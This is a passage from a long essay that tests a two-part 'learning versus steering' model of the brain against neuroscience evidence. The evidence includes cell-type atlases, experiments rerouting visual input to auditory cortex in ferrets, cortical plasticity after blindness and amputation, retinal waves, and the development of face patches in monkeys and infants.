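where c is a constant and the exponent a sets how fast types accumulate. Taking logarithms gives log T = log c + a × log N, so on a graph with logarithmic axes the regions would fall along a straight line with slope a.

If the exponent were 0, the number of types would stay the same however large the region, and if it were 1, doubling the neurons would double the types. As an invented example, a tenfold increase in neurons would bring about 1.6 times as many types with an exponent of 0.2, and about 16 times as many with an exponent of 1.2. Chen and Macosko call the learning regions sublinear (an exponent below 1) and the steering regions superlinear (an exponent above 1). They give no fitted value for either in the text.

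That omission matters because the exponent depends partly on where anatomists draw the borders. Suppose two neighbouring cortical areas of equal size contain the same 100 types. Merging them into one region doubles the neurons but adds no types, so the exponent calculated from the single area and the merged region is 0. If two equally large clumps of brainstem neurons have 20 types each and share none, merging them doubles both numbers, and the exponent is 1. Much of the contrast between the two laws may therefore reflect a simpler finding, that cortical areas share most of their types while brainstem structures have their own.

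An exponent above 1 is a stronger claim, because it requires large steering regions to have more types per neuron than small ones. That pattern cannot continue indefinitely, since a region cannot have more types than neurons. The regions that Chen and Macosko plot all come from the mouse, so the graph cannot show what happens when evolution enlarges a brain. To find out, researchers would have to count types in the same region across animals with small and large brains. The existing totals don't suggest rapid growth. The human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as the mouse brain, but its atlas lists fewer types at the finest level. This comparison is also weak evidence, however, because the teams sampled and clustered their cells so differently.

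Chen and Macosko list the thalamus with the hypothalamus among the deep regions where cell types are most diverse, whereas Yao and colleagues found few types in the thalamus for its size. The lower count would fit Byrnes's view that the thalamus is partly an extension of the cortex's learning machinery.

### How far the counts support the model

Any count of cell types depends on how many cells researchers sample and how finely they divide them. Earlier surveys of the mouse brain, which sampled 500,000 to 700,000 cells, found several hundred types. According to *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas*, a later project found about 100 in the primary motor cortex alone. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* reviews a single family of inhibitory neurons in the cortex, for which the number of proposed types doubled or tripled from one study to the next. Yao and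 colleagues warn that some of their clusters may not be true types.

The difference between regions is more reliable than the totals. Even when cells are grouped into subclasses, which are much coarser divisions, the brainstem's excitatory group has more than twice as many subclasses as that of the cortex and its neighbours. Some of the brainstem's variety is probably also missing from the data. Yao and colleagues lost many large neurons from the midbrain and hindbrain when they broke up the tissue. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* sampled only small parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where the mix of cells changes over short distances.

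But the deep types are less distinct than Chen and Macosko's term "bespoke" suggests. In the atlas by Yao and colleagues, clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem differ from one another by fewer genes than clusters in the cortex do. A single cortical area also contains more clusters than many of the small structures in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering regions have a high total because they consist of many such structures, each with its own slightly different cells, whereas the cortex reuses much of its rich set of cells.

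The amygdala fits Byrnes's map poorly. He groups part of it with the striatum, on the learning side, but Yao and colleagues found that the neurons in its striatum-like part closely resemble those at the front of the hypothalamus and also form many small, localised clusters. Chen and Macosko do not mention the amygdala by name when they list the learning regions. If variety of cell types is a sign of steering, this part of the amygdala looks more like a steering region than it does in Byrnes's scheme.

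Even a perfect count of cell types would not show how a circuit came to be useful. Having few types limits how precisely the genome can specify connections, but a cell's position provides a further label. In the human atlas, gene activity in one large group of excitatory neurons changes gradually across the cortex, and neighbouring areas tend to resemble each other. These gradients could in principle guide some innate wiring between cells of the same type. They would be better suited to laying out a rough map than to storing detailed knowledge, so the small number of types is stronger evidence against an elaborately pretrained cortex than against a slightly pretrained one.

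A large number of cell types also doesn't show that a region's function is fixed. For example, the hypothalamic neurons that came to distinguish male from female mice after sexual experience are in a region with many cell types. The variety may also partly reflect how the brain developed. The clusters in all these atlases largely follow embryonic origin, and the brainstem forms from a series of segments in which different genes are active. Two neurons from different segments may therefore keep different molecular signatures even if they do much the same job. To show that the variety exists to serve innate drives, researchers would have to match many more cell types to particular functions. Langlieb and colleagues note that a large share of the types they found have barely been studied with modern methods.

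Yao and colleagues also suggest that the deep types have changed little during evolution because survival depends on them, while the cells of the upper regions have expanded and diversified more quickly. Chen and Macosko hold almost the reverse, that steering regions keep gaining new types while learning regions mostly gain more cells of existing types. Present-day data from one species cannot settle this disagreement.

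### Differences between cortical areas

The excitatory neurons of the cortex pose the most direct challenge to uniformity. Tasic and colleagues (2018) compared the mouse visual cortex with a motor area near the front of the brain. The two areas shared nearly all their inhibitory types, but most excitatory types appeared in only one of them. The pattern is milder in the human atlas, where most inhibitory clusters include cells from every cortical area sampled, while some excitatory clusters are concentrated in particular areas, such as the visual cortex.

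Langlieb and colleagues found that this contrast extends beyond the cortex. Inhibitory neurons in the cortex have close molecular relatives in the striatum, pallidum and hypothalamus, but its excitatory neurons have them only in other cortical structures. Similarly, in the striatum and cerebellum, the cells that send signals out of the region are more specialised than those that act locally.

Excitatory neurons make up most of the cortex and carry its output, so a defender of uniformity has to explain why they differ between areas. They may differ because they send their fibres to different places. A motor area, for example, needs cells that reach the brainstem and spinal cord, and the model already allows the genome to set large-scale wiring. This explanation would fail if the differences in gene activity also changed how the neurons compute or learn, beyond what an adjustment of settings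 could cover. Cell atlases record only which genes a neuron uses, so finding out whether two areas apply the same learning rule would require recordings from working circuits.

Some of the differences may result from experience. Langlieb and colleagues say it is still unclear which of their clusters are fixed during development and which change with the adult animal's experiences. Time of day seems to matter little. When Yao and colleagues included cells collected during the dark phase of the daily cycle, they fell into the same clusters as the other cells, with few exceptions.

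Experience in early life matters more. Gao and colleagues (2025) followed the mouse visual cortex from the embryo to adulthood and found that the broad classes of cell were in place by birth, while many finer types emerged around the time the eyes opened and over the next week or so. A genetic timetable does not fully explain this sequence. When Cheng and colleagues (2022) raised mice in the dark, the excitatory types of the upper layers failed to separate normally, while the inhibitory types and the excitatory types of the deep layers developed much as usual. At least some of the types that distinguish a visual area therefore depend partly on visual experience.

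## What rewiring and sensory loss show about the cortex

Raising a mouse in the dark takes away its visual cortex's normal input. A more drastic test is to give one cortical area the input that normally goes to another and see what develops. Neuroscientists have done this in animals, and have also studied people who were born without a sense or who lost a limb. Discussions of the results often run together three claims:

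- Cortex can process unfamiliar input, such as visual signals in an area that normally handles sound.
- Cortex can change what it computes, so that an area performs an operation it would not normally perform.
- Cortex starts with no useful content, which is the claim the two-part model needs.

The ability to handle a new kind of input doesn't show that a system started out empty. A pocket calculator can add prices or distances without changing what it computes. An image-recognition network trained on holiday photographs does change what it computes when it learns to read X-rays, but it already had useful weights before it saw one.

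### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

Signals from the ear normally reach the auditory cortex through the auditory part of the thalamus. In 1988 Mriganka Sur, Preston Garraghty and Anna Roe reported that they had sent signals from the eye along the same route in ferrets. They built on work by Gerald Schneider, who had found that damaging a newborn hamster's superior colliculus made retinal fibres grow into unusual places. In the ferrets, the researchers also cut the fibres that carry signals from the ear to the auditory thalamus. Retinal fibres that had lost one of their usual targets then grew into the auditory thalamus instead.

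*Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* (Desgent and Ptito, 2012) explains why the operation has to come so early. In a newborn ferret, the fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the cortex. They later connect as usual, so the auditory cortex receives visual signals through its normal wiring from the thalamus.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for an arrangement typical of visual cortex, where many neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle and those with similar preferences sit together in patches. Around certain points, called pinwheel centres, the preferred angle rotates like the spokes of a wheel. The team showed striped patterns to four rewired adult ferrets and three normal ones, and recorded the slight changes in light reflected from the cortex that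 accompany its activity.

The rewired auditory cortex had an orientation map too. Its neurons were as sharply tuned to angle as those in normal visual cortex, but the map was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in visual cortex. Its sideways connections had also changed. A small injection of tracer dye revealed about 12 patches of connected cells, as in visual cortex, compared with four in normal auditory cortex. These patches were larger and less regularly spaced than those in visual cortex.

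The ferret's auditory cortex received plenty of activity, but in a new pattern, and its connections developed differently as a result. Closing an animal's eyes cannot provide this kind of evidence, because it reduces activity in general. The ferret result supports the claim that cortex can process unfamiliar input. It also gives some support to the claim that cortex can change what it computes, since auditory cortex does not normally detect the angles of edges.

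*Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*, a review of how to divide up the cortex, notes that the auditory thalamus kept its normal arrangement of cells despite the new input. Sur's laboratory also found that the retinal fibres lined up by following a chemical gradient already present there. The map may therefore be crude partly because the genome had laid down this architecture for hearing. Poorer input may also have contributed, because most of the retinal fibres that reached the auditory thalamus came from a different class of cell than the fibres that normally supply the visual cortex.

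### Whether the ferrets could see with it

An orientation map might form without being useful to the animal, so Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested how rewired ferrets behaved. Many researchers had assumed that activity in a given sensory area always produces the same kind of sensation, according to Georgia State University's account of Pallas's work. Pressing on a closed eyelid, for example, produces flashes of light even though the stimulus is touch. By the same reasoning, activity in the auditory cortex should always produce a sensation of sound.

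The researchers rewired only one hemisphere, so light on one side of the ferrets' view reached normal visual cortex and light on the other side reached auditory cortex. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the ferrets learned to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light on their normal side. When a light first appeared on the rewired side, they went the way they had learned for light. Mind Hacks concludes that they experienced it as light, but the behaviour shows only that they grouped it with other lights.

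The rewired hemisphere still had some ordinary visual pathways, which might have produced the ferrets' responses to light. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and John Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins, describe how the team ruled this out. Destroying the visual thalamus on the rewired side made no significant difference to the ferrets' performance. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex sharply reduced their responses to light there but not to sound. The ferrets could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than through the normal one.

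Desgent and Ptito report that rewired hamsters whose visual cortex had been removed learned visual tasks as well as normal animals did. When researchers then destroyed the auditory cortex, the hamsters behaved like ordinary hamsters that had lost their visual cortex.

These animals could clearly use unfamiliar input, but they were adults whose auditory cortex had been receiving visual signals since infancy. That cortex could have started out empty, or it could have started with weights suited to sound and then replaced them. The results are evidence against auditory content so firmly built in that experience could not override it. They are weaker evidence against a mild form of the "pretrained" view, in which every sensory area starts with a few general-purpose detectors that suit both sights and sounds.

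### Transplanted visual cortex

In 1991, Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary reported transplanting pieces of visual cortex from rat embryos into the part of newborn rats' cortex that handles touch. In rodents, this area contains barrels, clusters of cells that each receive signals mainly from one whisker. Visual cortex normally has none, but fibres from the thalamus grew into the transplants, and barrels formed there.

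The embryonic tissue was evidently not committed to a visual layout, and the incoming fibres seem to have determined where the barrels formed. But the evidence was anatomical, so it shows only that the tissue could adopt another area's structure. It does not show whether the rats could feel with the tissue, or whether the tissue held any useful content when the surgeons moved it. A barrel receives a whisker's signals, and it can exist before the animal has learned anything from them.

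### The visual cortex of blind people

In people who are blind from birth or early childhood, the visual cortex loses its normal input without surgery. Norihiro Sadato and colleagues reported in 1996 that the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, becomes active when blind people read Braille. To test whether this activity helped them read, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues (1997) disrupted it with magnetic pulses from a coil held against the head. Pulses over the visual cortex doubled reading errors compared with pulses into the air.

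Later studies found that the visual cortex of blind people was active during language, number and memory tasks. Magnetic pulses applied there also interfered with the processing of word meanings. In 2017 Marina Bedny, who had worked on the language studies, proposed that human cortical areas are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that each could take on a wide range of unrelated functions.

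If the visual cortex does help blind people understand sentences, that would be stronger evidence than the ferret experiments that cortex can change what it computes. Sights and sounds both arrive as patterns spread over space or pitch, but grammar has little in common with either. An area that could learn grammar probably didn't start with much fixed knowledge of vision, though it could have started with a little and then lost or reused it.

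Makin and Krakauer think this reads far too much into the evidence. They note that pulses over visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the area that receives touch from the reading hand, which would be odd if visual cortex were only assisting with touch. They suggest that the pulses may have interfered with processing words instead, and warn that repeated pulses also affect distant areas. The suggestion about words would explain the odd result, but it also weakens their case, because language is further from vision than touch is. Their warning about distant effects is the better objection, since the pulses might have disrupted ordinary language areas.

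They also argue that most of these unusual responses lie outside the primary visual cortex, in higher areas that already respond to touch or sound in sighted people. Sighted adults who learn to read Braille by touch activate an area that normally responds to printed words. Another area that normally responds to the sight of bodies responds in blind people when they feel models of hands. On this account, such an area performs the same function with input from another sense. That would support the claim that cortex can process unfamiliar input, but not the claim that it can change what it computes.

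### The case against reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer conclude that cortical reorganisation does not exist as a distinct form of plasticity. To count a change as reorganisation, they require that a cortical area receive an input it does not normally receive, that it perform a computation it does not perform in an ordinary animal, and that the rest of the brain use the result to guide behaviour.

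They propose instead that experience strengthens inputs that were present all along. Their example is mice that had lost one whisker's barrel to a stroke. Some neurons in the neighbouring barrels had always responded weakly to that whisker. When experimenters plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mice to rely on that one, these existing responses grew stronger rather than neurons switching to it from other whiskers.

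Findings in deaf cats fit this account well. One higher auditory area normally helps a cat locate sounds. When researchers cooled this area to switch it off temporarily, deaf cats had trouble locating lights, but hearing cats did not. In deaf cats, the area seems to have kept computing location, using vision instead of hearing. Some of its neurons responded to light in hearing cats too, though fewer than in deaf cats. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect the deaf cats' vision.

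The ferrets are harder to explain this way. Makin and Krakauer accept that the auditory cortex received a new input and developed a new kind of map. But they argue that the ferrets did not meet all three criteria, because detecting a light does not require a map of angles. The ferrets also told fine stripes from coarse ones, which is more than detection, but that test did not require them to judge angles either. So the objection has some merit, although it sets a demanding standard.

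Strengthening of existing inputs does not explain the ferrets' map well. Normal ferrets do have some visual signals in their auditory cortex. Bizley and King (2009), in *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex*, report that flashes of light affected 15% to 20% of neurons in the primary auditory areas, often only by altering how they responded to sound. But when Sharma and colleagues showed moving stripes to two normal ferrets, their imaging method detected no visual activity in the primary auditory cortex. The rewired ferrets also had a new route from the eye to the thalamus, which strengthening existing inputs could not have created.

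Makin and Krakauer treat that route as one that would never arise naturally. Findings in other animals cast doubt on this. Desgent and Ptito describe hamsters that lost both eyes at birth. Fibres from the auditory midbrain grew into their visual thalamus, and 63% of the neurons in their primary visual cortex came to respond to sound. The blind mole rat, which has hardly any sight, has a similar connection without any surgery. New inputs can therefore develop without surgery to redirect them, at least in some rodents.

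Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as a computation. Suppose engineers train two copies of an untrained network, one on pictures and the other on sound recordings. Both use the same learning rule, but one ends up with detectors for edges and the other with detectors for syllables. The two networks perform the same computation if the word refers to the learning rule, but very different ones if it refers to the finished detectors. Makin and Krakauer explain the ferret results by saying that visual and auditory cortex share a basic architecture and perform some of the same operations on any input. That is close to cortical uniformity, which Byrnes counts in his model's favour.

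They doubt that the same thing would happen everywhere in the cortex. If surgeons could send retinal fibres to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure, it might not develop a visual map. That would be evidence against the claim that the cortex is uniform, but not against the claim that it starts out with no knowledge.

Makin and Krakauer also conclude that the assignment of functions to cortical areas is probably largely fixed at birth. This need not contradict the two-part model. The genome could direct signals from the eye to one area and signals from the hand to another, while leaving each area to learn from the signals it receives.

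### Body maps after amputation

The best-known evidence for takeover in adults came from monkeys that had lost a finger. The part of the cortex that had responded to the lost finger began to respond to the neighbouring fingers. Makin and Krakauer argue that the way researchers mapped the cortex created much of this effect. The researchers assigned each spot to whichever body part produced the largest response there, and a missing finger cannot produce any response.

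In a study of human volunteers, researchers numbed one finger, and the neighbouring fingers seemed to take over its area of the cortex. But the researchers got statistically the same map from scans taken before the anaesthetic when they left that finger out of the comparison, because the area had already been responding to the neighbouring fingers, only more weakly.

Makin's group then followed three adults who were due to have an arm amputated (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025, *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*). They scanned each person twice before the operation and again three and six months after it. They also scanned one person after 18 months and another after five years. During the scans, the participants tapped their fingers, pursed their lips and flexed their toes. After the operation, they tried to move their phantom fingers, the missing fingers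 they could still feel. Muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted when they tried, which showed that they weren't only imagining the movement.

The maps hardly changed. For each finger, the pattern of activity six months after surgery correlated with the pattern before it at between 0.68 and 0.91, which was within the range for 16 people with both arms. The team trained a program on the scans from before surgery to recognise fingers, then tested it on the phantom movements. It scored 90% for one person after 18 months, 67% for another after five years and 89% for the third after six months, all significantly above chance. The person with the lowest score had trouble controlling the hand before surgery.

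Activity from the lips did not spread into the hand area. In some comparisons the fingers became slightly less distinct from one another. Twenty-six other amputees, who had lost a limb 23.5 years earlier on average, had similar hand and lip maps.

Ben Godde, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the study, partly defends the older view in *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation* (2025), by the science journalist Angie Voyles Askham. He says that uncovering old connections still changes how neurons respond, and he counts this as a form of reorganisation. He also notes that researchers mapped the monkeys' cortex by touching the skin but mapped the amputees' by asking them to attempt movements, so the two kinds of map might behave differently. Makin replies that moving the lips also stimulates touch receptors, and that the lip map did not move.

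Makin's reply is reasonable for the lips but not for the missing hand, which nobody can touch. The scans show that the brain's commands to the hand still activate its old territory, but they don't rule out that touch on other parts of the body activates it too. Godde also suspects that the participants' injuries had reduced the signals from their arms before the first scan, so some changes had already happened. Schone and colleagues found normal hand activity before surgery, which makes this less likely. The study had only three participants, but it compared each person before and after surgery, which earlier studies of amputees could not do.

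### Why adults are a poor guide to newborns

Those three adults had used their hands for many years before losing one. By then, a hand map learned from scratch could look the same as an innate one, and either might persist after the hand was gone. An artificial network likewise keeps its weights when training stops. The two-part model allows learning to slow with age, so it is consistent with an adult cortex that resists change. Schone and colleagues suggest that signals from elsewhere in the brain, such as commands to move, maintain the map.

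The effect of losing an input depends heavily on the age at which it happens. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for several months. Afterwards, nearly all the neurons they tested in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. The same treatment had much less effect on adult cats. Makin and Krakauer reply that most of these neurons originally received input from both eyes, so this result is also an example of strengthening, but the difference between kittens and adults remains.

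People show similar differences. An adult who loses the visual cortex on one side usually becomes blind in half the field of view, but some children born without it develop sight across the whole field. Schone and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have seen remapping in children with a missing limb. Timing can matter even before birth. In one strain of mice that never develops eyes, fibres from the auditory midbrain grow into the visual thalamus, but this does not happen in mice that lose their eyes at birth.

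A newborn cortex could be flexible and still contain some knowledge, since a network with useful starting weights may also be easy to retrain. Of the cases Makin and Krakauer discuss, children born with dense cataracts come closest to testing whether the cortex starts with such knowledge. Surgeons have removed these cataracts from children as old as 12. The children could make out some things immediately, and they were susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. If they had never had any useful vision, this would be evidence that the cortex has some visual knowledge without learning it.

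But cataracts may let some light through, and the cortex could have learned something from years of blurred vision. Makin and Krakauer answer this with an experiment in which fish developed working visual circuits without any neural activity to guide them. However, fish have no cortex. Their main visual centre is the counterpart of the superior colliculus, which the genome is already supposed to build under the two-part model.

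## Structure in the cortex before experience

A newborn mammal's cortex already has its areas in the usual places, and these areas contain maps of the eye and the body. In some species, the cortex has neurons tuned to edges before the animal has seen any. Such structure would contradict the two-part model only if it amounted to ready-made knowledge that guides behaviour.

### How the areas get their places

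In 1988 the neuroscientist Pasko Rakic proposed that the embryo lays out the cortex as a "protomap". New neurons come from dividing cells deep in the wall of the hemisphere and travel outwards to form the cortex. Rakic suggested that the dividing cells already differ chemically according to the area they will supply, and pass those differences on to the neurons they produce. A year later Dennis O'Leary proposed a "protocortex", which is much the same everywhere until fibres growing in from the thalamus divide it into areas.

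*Generating the Cerebral Cortical Area Map* (Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori, 2003) reviews the evidence that came to favour a version of the protomap. Excitatory neurons travel more or less straight outwards, which answers an early objection that newborn neurons scatter sideways and would scramble any map they carried. Most of the neurons that do scatter are inhibitory cells from another part of the forebrain. The first regional differences also don't depend on thalamic fibres. Genes still become active in their usual regions in mutant mice whose thalamic fibres fail to reach the cortex properly, and in pieces of embryonic cortex grown in isolation.

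Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove investigated what sets up the protomap by altering the supply of FGF8, a growth factor released by cells at the front of the embryonic cortex. Its concentration falls towards the back, so it could mark a cell's position. In experiments published in 2001, they inserted genes into the cortex of mouse embryos about halfway through gestation and examined the mice after birth. Extra FGF8 at the front enlarged the areas there and moved the whisker barrels backwards. Reducing the available FGF8 with a decoy receptor moved the barrels forwards.

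Adding a new source of FGF8 at the back gave some mice extra barrels. In several of these mice, the extra barrels formed a separate second whisker map, apparently a mirror image of the first. A gradient explains the reversal, because the concentration of FGF8 falls from front to back as usual and then rises again towards the new source, so the same concentrations occur a second time in the opposite order. In later experiments, Grove's laboratory added FGF8 a day earlier, which could produce a whole second set of areas, including frontal, touch, visual and auditory cortex.

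These experiments are strong evidence that genes determine where the areas go. But FGF8 gives a cell only a position, which may be enough to attract fibres carrying whisker signals but does not specify what any pattern of those signals means. In UChicago Medicine's *A new model of cerebral cortex development* (2001), Grove suggested that evolution might add new areas by changing the signalling of a single protein. This would be a simple way to enlarge the cortex if a new area could learn its job, but much less useful if every area needed its own innate knowledge.

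In some mutant mice, fibres from the thalamus reach the wrong parts of the cortex while the cortex's own pattern of gene activity stays normal. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori conclude that the thalamus and cortex first develop their patterns separately and then adjust to each other.

### Tuned neurons before the eyes open

In 1963 Hubel and Wiesel reported that neurons in the visual cortex of kittens with no visual experience already responded best to edges at particular angles, though more sluggishly than those in adult cats. Such a neuron needs less genetic instruction than it might seem. It receives signals through the thalamus from several small spots in the field of view. If these spots lie in a row, an edge along the row activates all the inputs at once and the neuron fires, whereas an edge across the row activates only one or two.

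Genes could guide the connections into rows, but even random connections would produce weak tuning, because a few neighbouring spots rarely form a perfectly round cluster. Spontaneous activity could then strengthen this tuning. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes three stages of such activity in mice. Diffuse waves of firing begin to cross the retina a few days before birth. For about the first ten days after birth, slow, more coherent waves cross it about once a minute. Faster waves follow, in which cells that signal brightening and cells that signal darkening fire one after the other.

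The front of a retinal wave is a moving edge, and the retinal cells along it fire together. A cortical neuron that strengthens the connections that are active when it fires will therefore tend to keep inputs that lie in a line. Simulations suggest that neurons could learn to detect edges this way. Some applied sparse coding, which represents each pattern with as few active units as possible, to simulated waves and produced units resembling the cortical neurons that detect an edge at one place. Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014), in *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, used a rule that favours slowly changing features and produced units resembling neurons that respond to an edge anywhere within a small region. May, Dauphin and Gjorgjieva (2024), in *Pre-training artificial neural networks with spontaneous retinal activity improves motion prediction*, found that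 networks first trained on retinal waves became better at predicting motion in natural scenes.

Showing that a real cortex learns this way is harder. *Glutamatergic Retinal Waves*, a 2016 review, described the late waves as well suited to producing orientation tuning. But to test this, researchers would have to change the waves' pattern without changing the amount of activity.

Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues (2021) came closer to such a test. They found that, for a few days before a mouse's eyes open, the waves tend to travel in the direction the scene will move across the retina when the animal runs forwards. When the team disrupted this direction, neurons that normally signal the direction of movement developed abnormally. In Williams's *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision*, the vision researcher David Berson, who was not involved, says this implies that evolution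 has built a visual system that can simulate what it will later see.

But the affected neurons were in the superior colliculus, which Byrnes assigns to the Steering Subsystem. The experiment therefore shows that practice before sight can shape a visual circuit, but not that it shapes the cortex. The result is also a little awkward for the model, because a brainstem circuit that tunes many neurons with practice data looks less like the work of the genome alone. Byrnes could reply that the practice only calibrates a detector whose function the genome has already fixed.

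Mutant mice without normal early waves don't settle whether the cortex needs those waves. Neurons in their visual cortex respond abnormally, and the mice have trouble following moving stripes. But *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* reports that their retinas have almost no selectivity for the direction of horizontal motion, so the cortex receives faulty signals from the start. The later waves travelled in the normal direction in these mutants, so their direction cannot explain the lack of selectivity, and the researchers found no other explanation.

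### Maps and face patches in young monkeys

Higher visual areas are a better place to look for innate knowledge, because neurons there respond to things like faces, hands and places. Arcaro and Livingstone (2017), in *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, scanned two macaques at 10 and 18 days old. Films of faces and scenes activated hardly any of their visual cortex, so the researchers relied on fluctuations in activity while nothing was on the screen, since connected areas tend to fluctuate together. They scanned the monkeys again when they were over 18 months old to locate 16 visual areas, then looked for the same areas in the early scans.

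Each area's activity correlated most strongly with that of its counterpart in the other hemisphere, less with that of the counterpart's neighbours, and least with that of more distant areas. The correlations also matched the adult maps of the visual field, even in inferotemporal cortex, where monkeys later develop regions that respond to faces. The sample was small, and both monkeys had been able to see for more than a week, so "at birth" is slightly inaccurate. But Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, cite similar maps in monkeys raised without seeing shapes and in people born blind, which suggests that the basic maps can form without sight.

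By contrast, face patches (clusters of hundreds of thousands of neurons that respond more to faces than to objects) emerged gradually over the first five or six months of life in the four infant macaques followed in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*.

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) tested whether monkeys have to see faces to develop face patches. They raised three macaques whose carers wore welding masks. The carers fed and played with the infants, which could also hear and smell other monkeys. According to Harvard Medical School's *Face Value*, the infants saw no faces for their first year. The researchers compared them with four monkeys that had grown up normally.

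The normal monkeys had four or five face patches in consistent places. The deprived monkeys had weak face responses or none, and the weak ones varied from scan to scan. Excluding areas that preferred objects, the pattern of face responses correlated between scans at 0.72 in normal monkeys and 0.02 in deprived ones. Yet the deprived monkeys had normal maps of the visual field and patches for hands, bodies and scenes. Their hand patches were about 50% larger than those of the normal monkeys.

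If the genome had built a face template into this part of the cortex, it should have left some trace. But the template might have disappeared without faces to maintain it, and the researchers say only that experience is necessary for the patches to form or to last. Scans show no patches in normal young infants, which counts against this possibility, but scans at that age miss a lot. Electrodes have detected face-selective neurons in macaques at five and a half weeks.

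A built-in map of the visual field could explain why face patches form in the same places in every monkey, even if nothing about faces is built in. Monkeys look straight at faces, so the cortex that covers the centre of the view is exposed to them most. That cortex also responds more to small, curved shapes, while the cortex that covers the edges of the view responds more to large, straight ones, which are common in buildings and other scenes. Experience then sharpens the response to whatever the animal sees most. Arcaro and Livingstone's review supports this account with young monkeys that learned to recognise symbols and developed symbol patches in consistent places. Children who played a lot of Pokémon likewise developed regions selective for its characters, although evolution cannot have produced a region specifically for them.

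Researchers still disagree about why infants look at faces. The deprived monkeys preferred to look at hands, so Arcaro, Schade and colleagues conclude that looking at faces is not innate. That conclusion conflicts with evidence that human newborns track faces and with other work on monkeys. *Face processing in animal models* cites evidence that Japanese macaques preferred faces after several months without seeing any. A weak early preference might fade if the infant never sees a face, which would reconcile the findings, but this is a guess.

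### Categories in human infants

Better scanning has lowered the age at which human infants appear to have regions selective for categories such as faces and scenes. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* (2017) found no region that responded more to faces or scenes than to objects, but that test included only six infants. Heather Kosakowski and colleagues (2022) then used a head coil designed for infants and found responses selective for faces, places and bodies in infants aged two to nine months, in the same locations as in adults. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, combined two sets of scans, from 65 infants aged 2.6 to 9.6 months, and again found face-selective responses. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* reports scene responses before infants can move around by themselves,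 so learning to navigate does not create them.

Scalp recordings suggest that responses to faces begin later. In *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains*, 17 infants aged three to four months did not yet have face responses, which emerged only after four months. The methods may explain part of the difference, since Kosakowski's infants watched films while this study used a rapid stream of images. Arcaro and Livingstone suspect that some early responses to films of faces reflect movement or simple image features. Kosakowski's comparisons with bodies and objects make this less likely, though films of faces, bodies and objects also differ in movement.

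O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) looked for finer distinctions in a much larger study, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*. They scanned awake infants who were looking at pictures of things such as animals, objects and trees. According to Scimex's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old*, the study included 130 two-month-olds, 65 of whom returned at nine months, and pictures from 12 categories. The researchers could predict which category a two-month-old was looking at from activity in the visual cortex. O'Doherty explains in The Transmitter's *infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* that different pictures of cats produced related patterns. The patterns also differed between animate and inanimate things, and became more refined by nine months.

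This organisation is surprisingly rich for such young infants, whose eyesight is still poor. But a two-month-old has been awake for roughly 500 hours, many of them spent looking at people and household objects. Nature Asia (2026) notes that the results raise the question of how much of the organisation comes from experience and how much is present from birth. The predictions also show only that the activity differed between categories, not that the infants could use those differences.

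### Face areas without sight or training

The brain's face area can respond to faces even in people who have never seen one. N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues (2020) had people who were blind from birth feel 3D-printed faces and other objects during a brain scan. Part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responded selectively to the faces. It was in about the same place as the face area in sighted people. The team suggested that long-range connections to other parts of the brain help determine this location.

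This weakens the idea that faces end up there only because people look straight at them. Arcaro and Livingstone reply that the brain's maps of vision and touch line up, and speculate that the centre of the visual map connects with the face region of the body map. Either explanation requires only innate wiring between areas. The participants were also adults who had felt their own faces, and probably other people's, for years, so they could easily have learned the response.

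Work on artificial networks also suggests that a unit can respond more to faces than to other things even if neither evolution nor experience shaped it to do so. Seungdae Baek, Se-Bum Paik and colleagues (2021) showed pictures to an untrained image-recognition network with random weights. Some of its units responded more to faces, and others to other kinds of object. Each unit combined simple features at random, and there were so many units that some happened to combine features common in faces.

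The team could use these units to detect faces only by training a classifier on their responses. Without the classifier, nothing in the network distinguished the useful units from the rest. This result fits Byrnes's argument that randomly mixed signals are useful only to a circuit that learns from them.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained a network on a standard set of pictures with every face removed. The network could still tell faces apart and developed face-selective units, though these were less specialised than usual. This is compatible with the lack of visible face patches in the face-deprived monkeys, because a scanner detects large clusters of similar neurons and could miss scattered face-selective ones.

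### Whether the claim can be tested

The two-part model can explain each of these findings. The layout of areas and the maps of the visual field are part of the architecture, edge detectors come from the architecture or from practice with retinal waves, and an infant's categories come from weeks of looking. Each explanation is plausible, but together they raise the suspicion that one of them would fit anything found in a young cortex.

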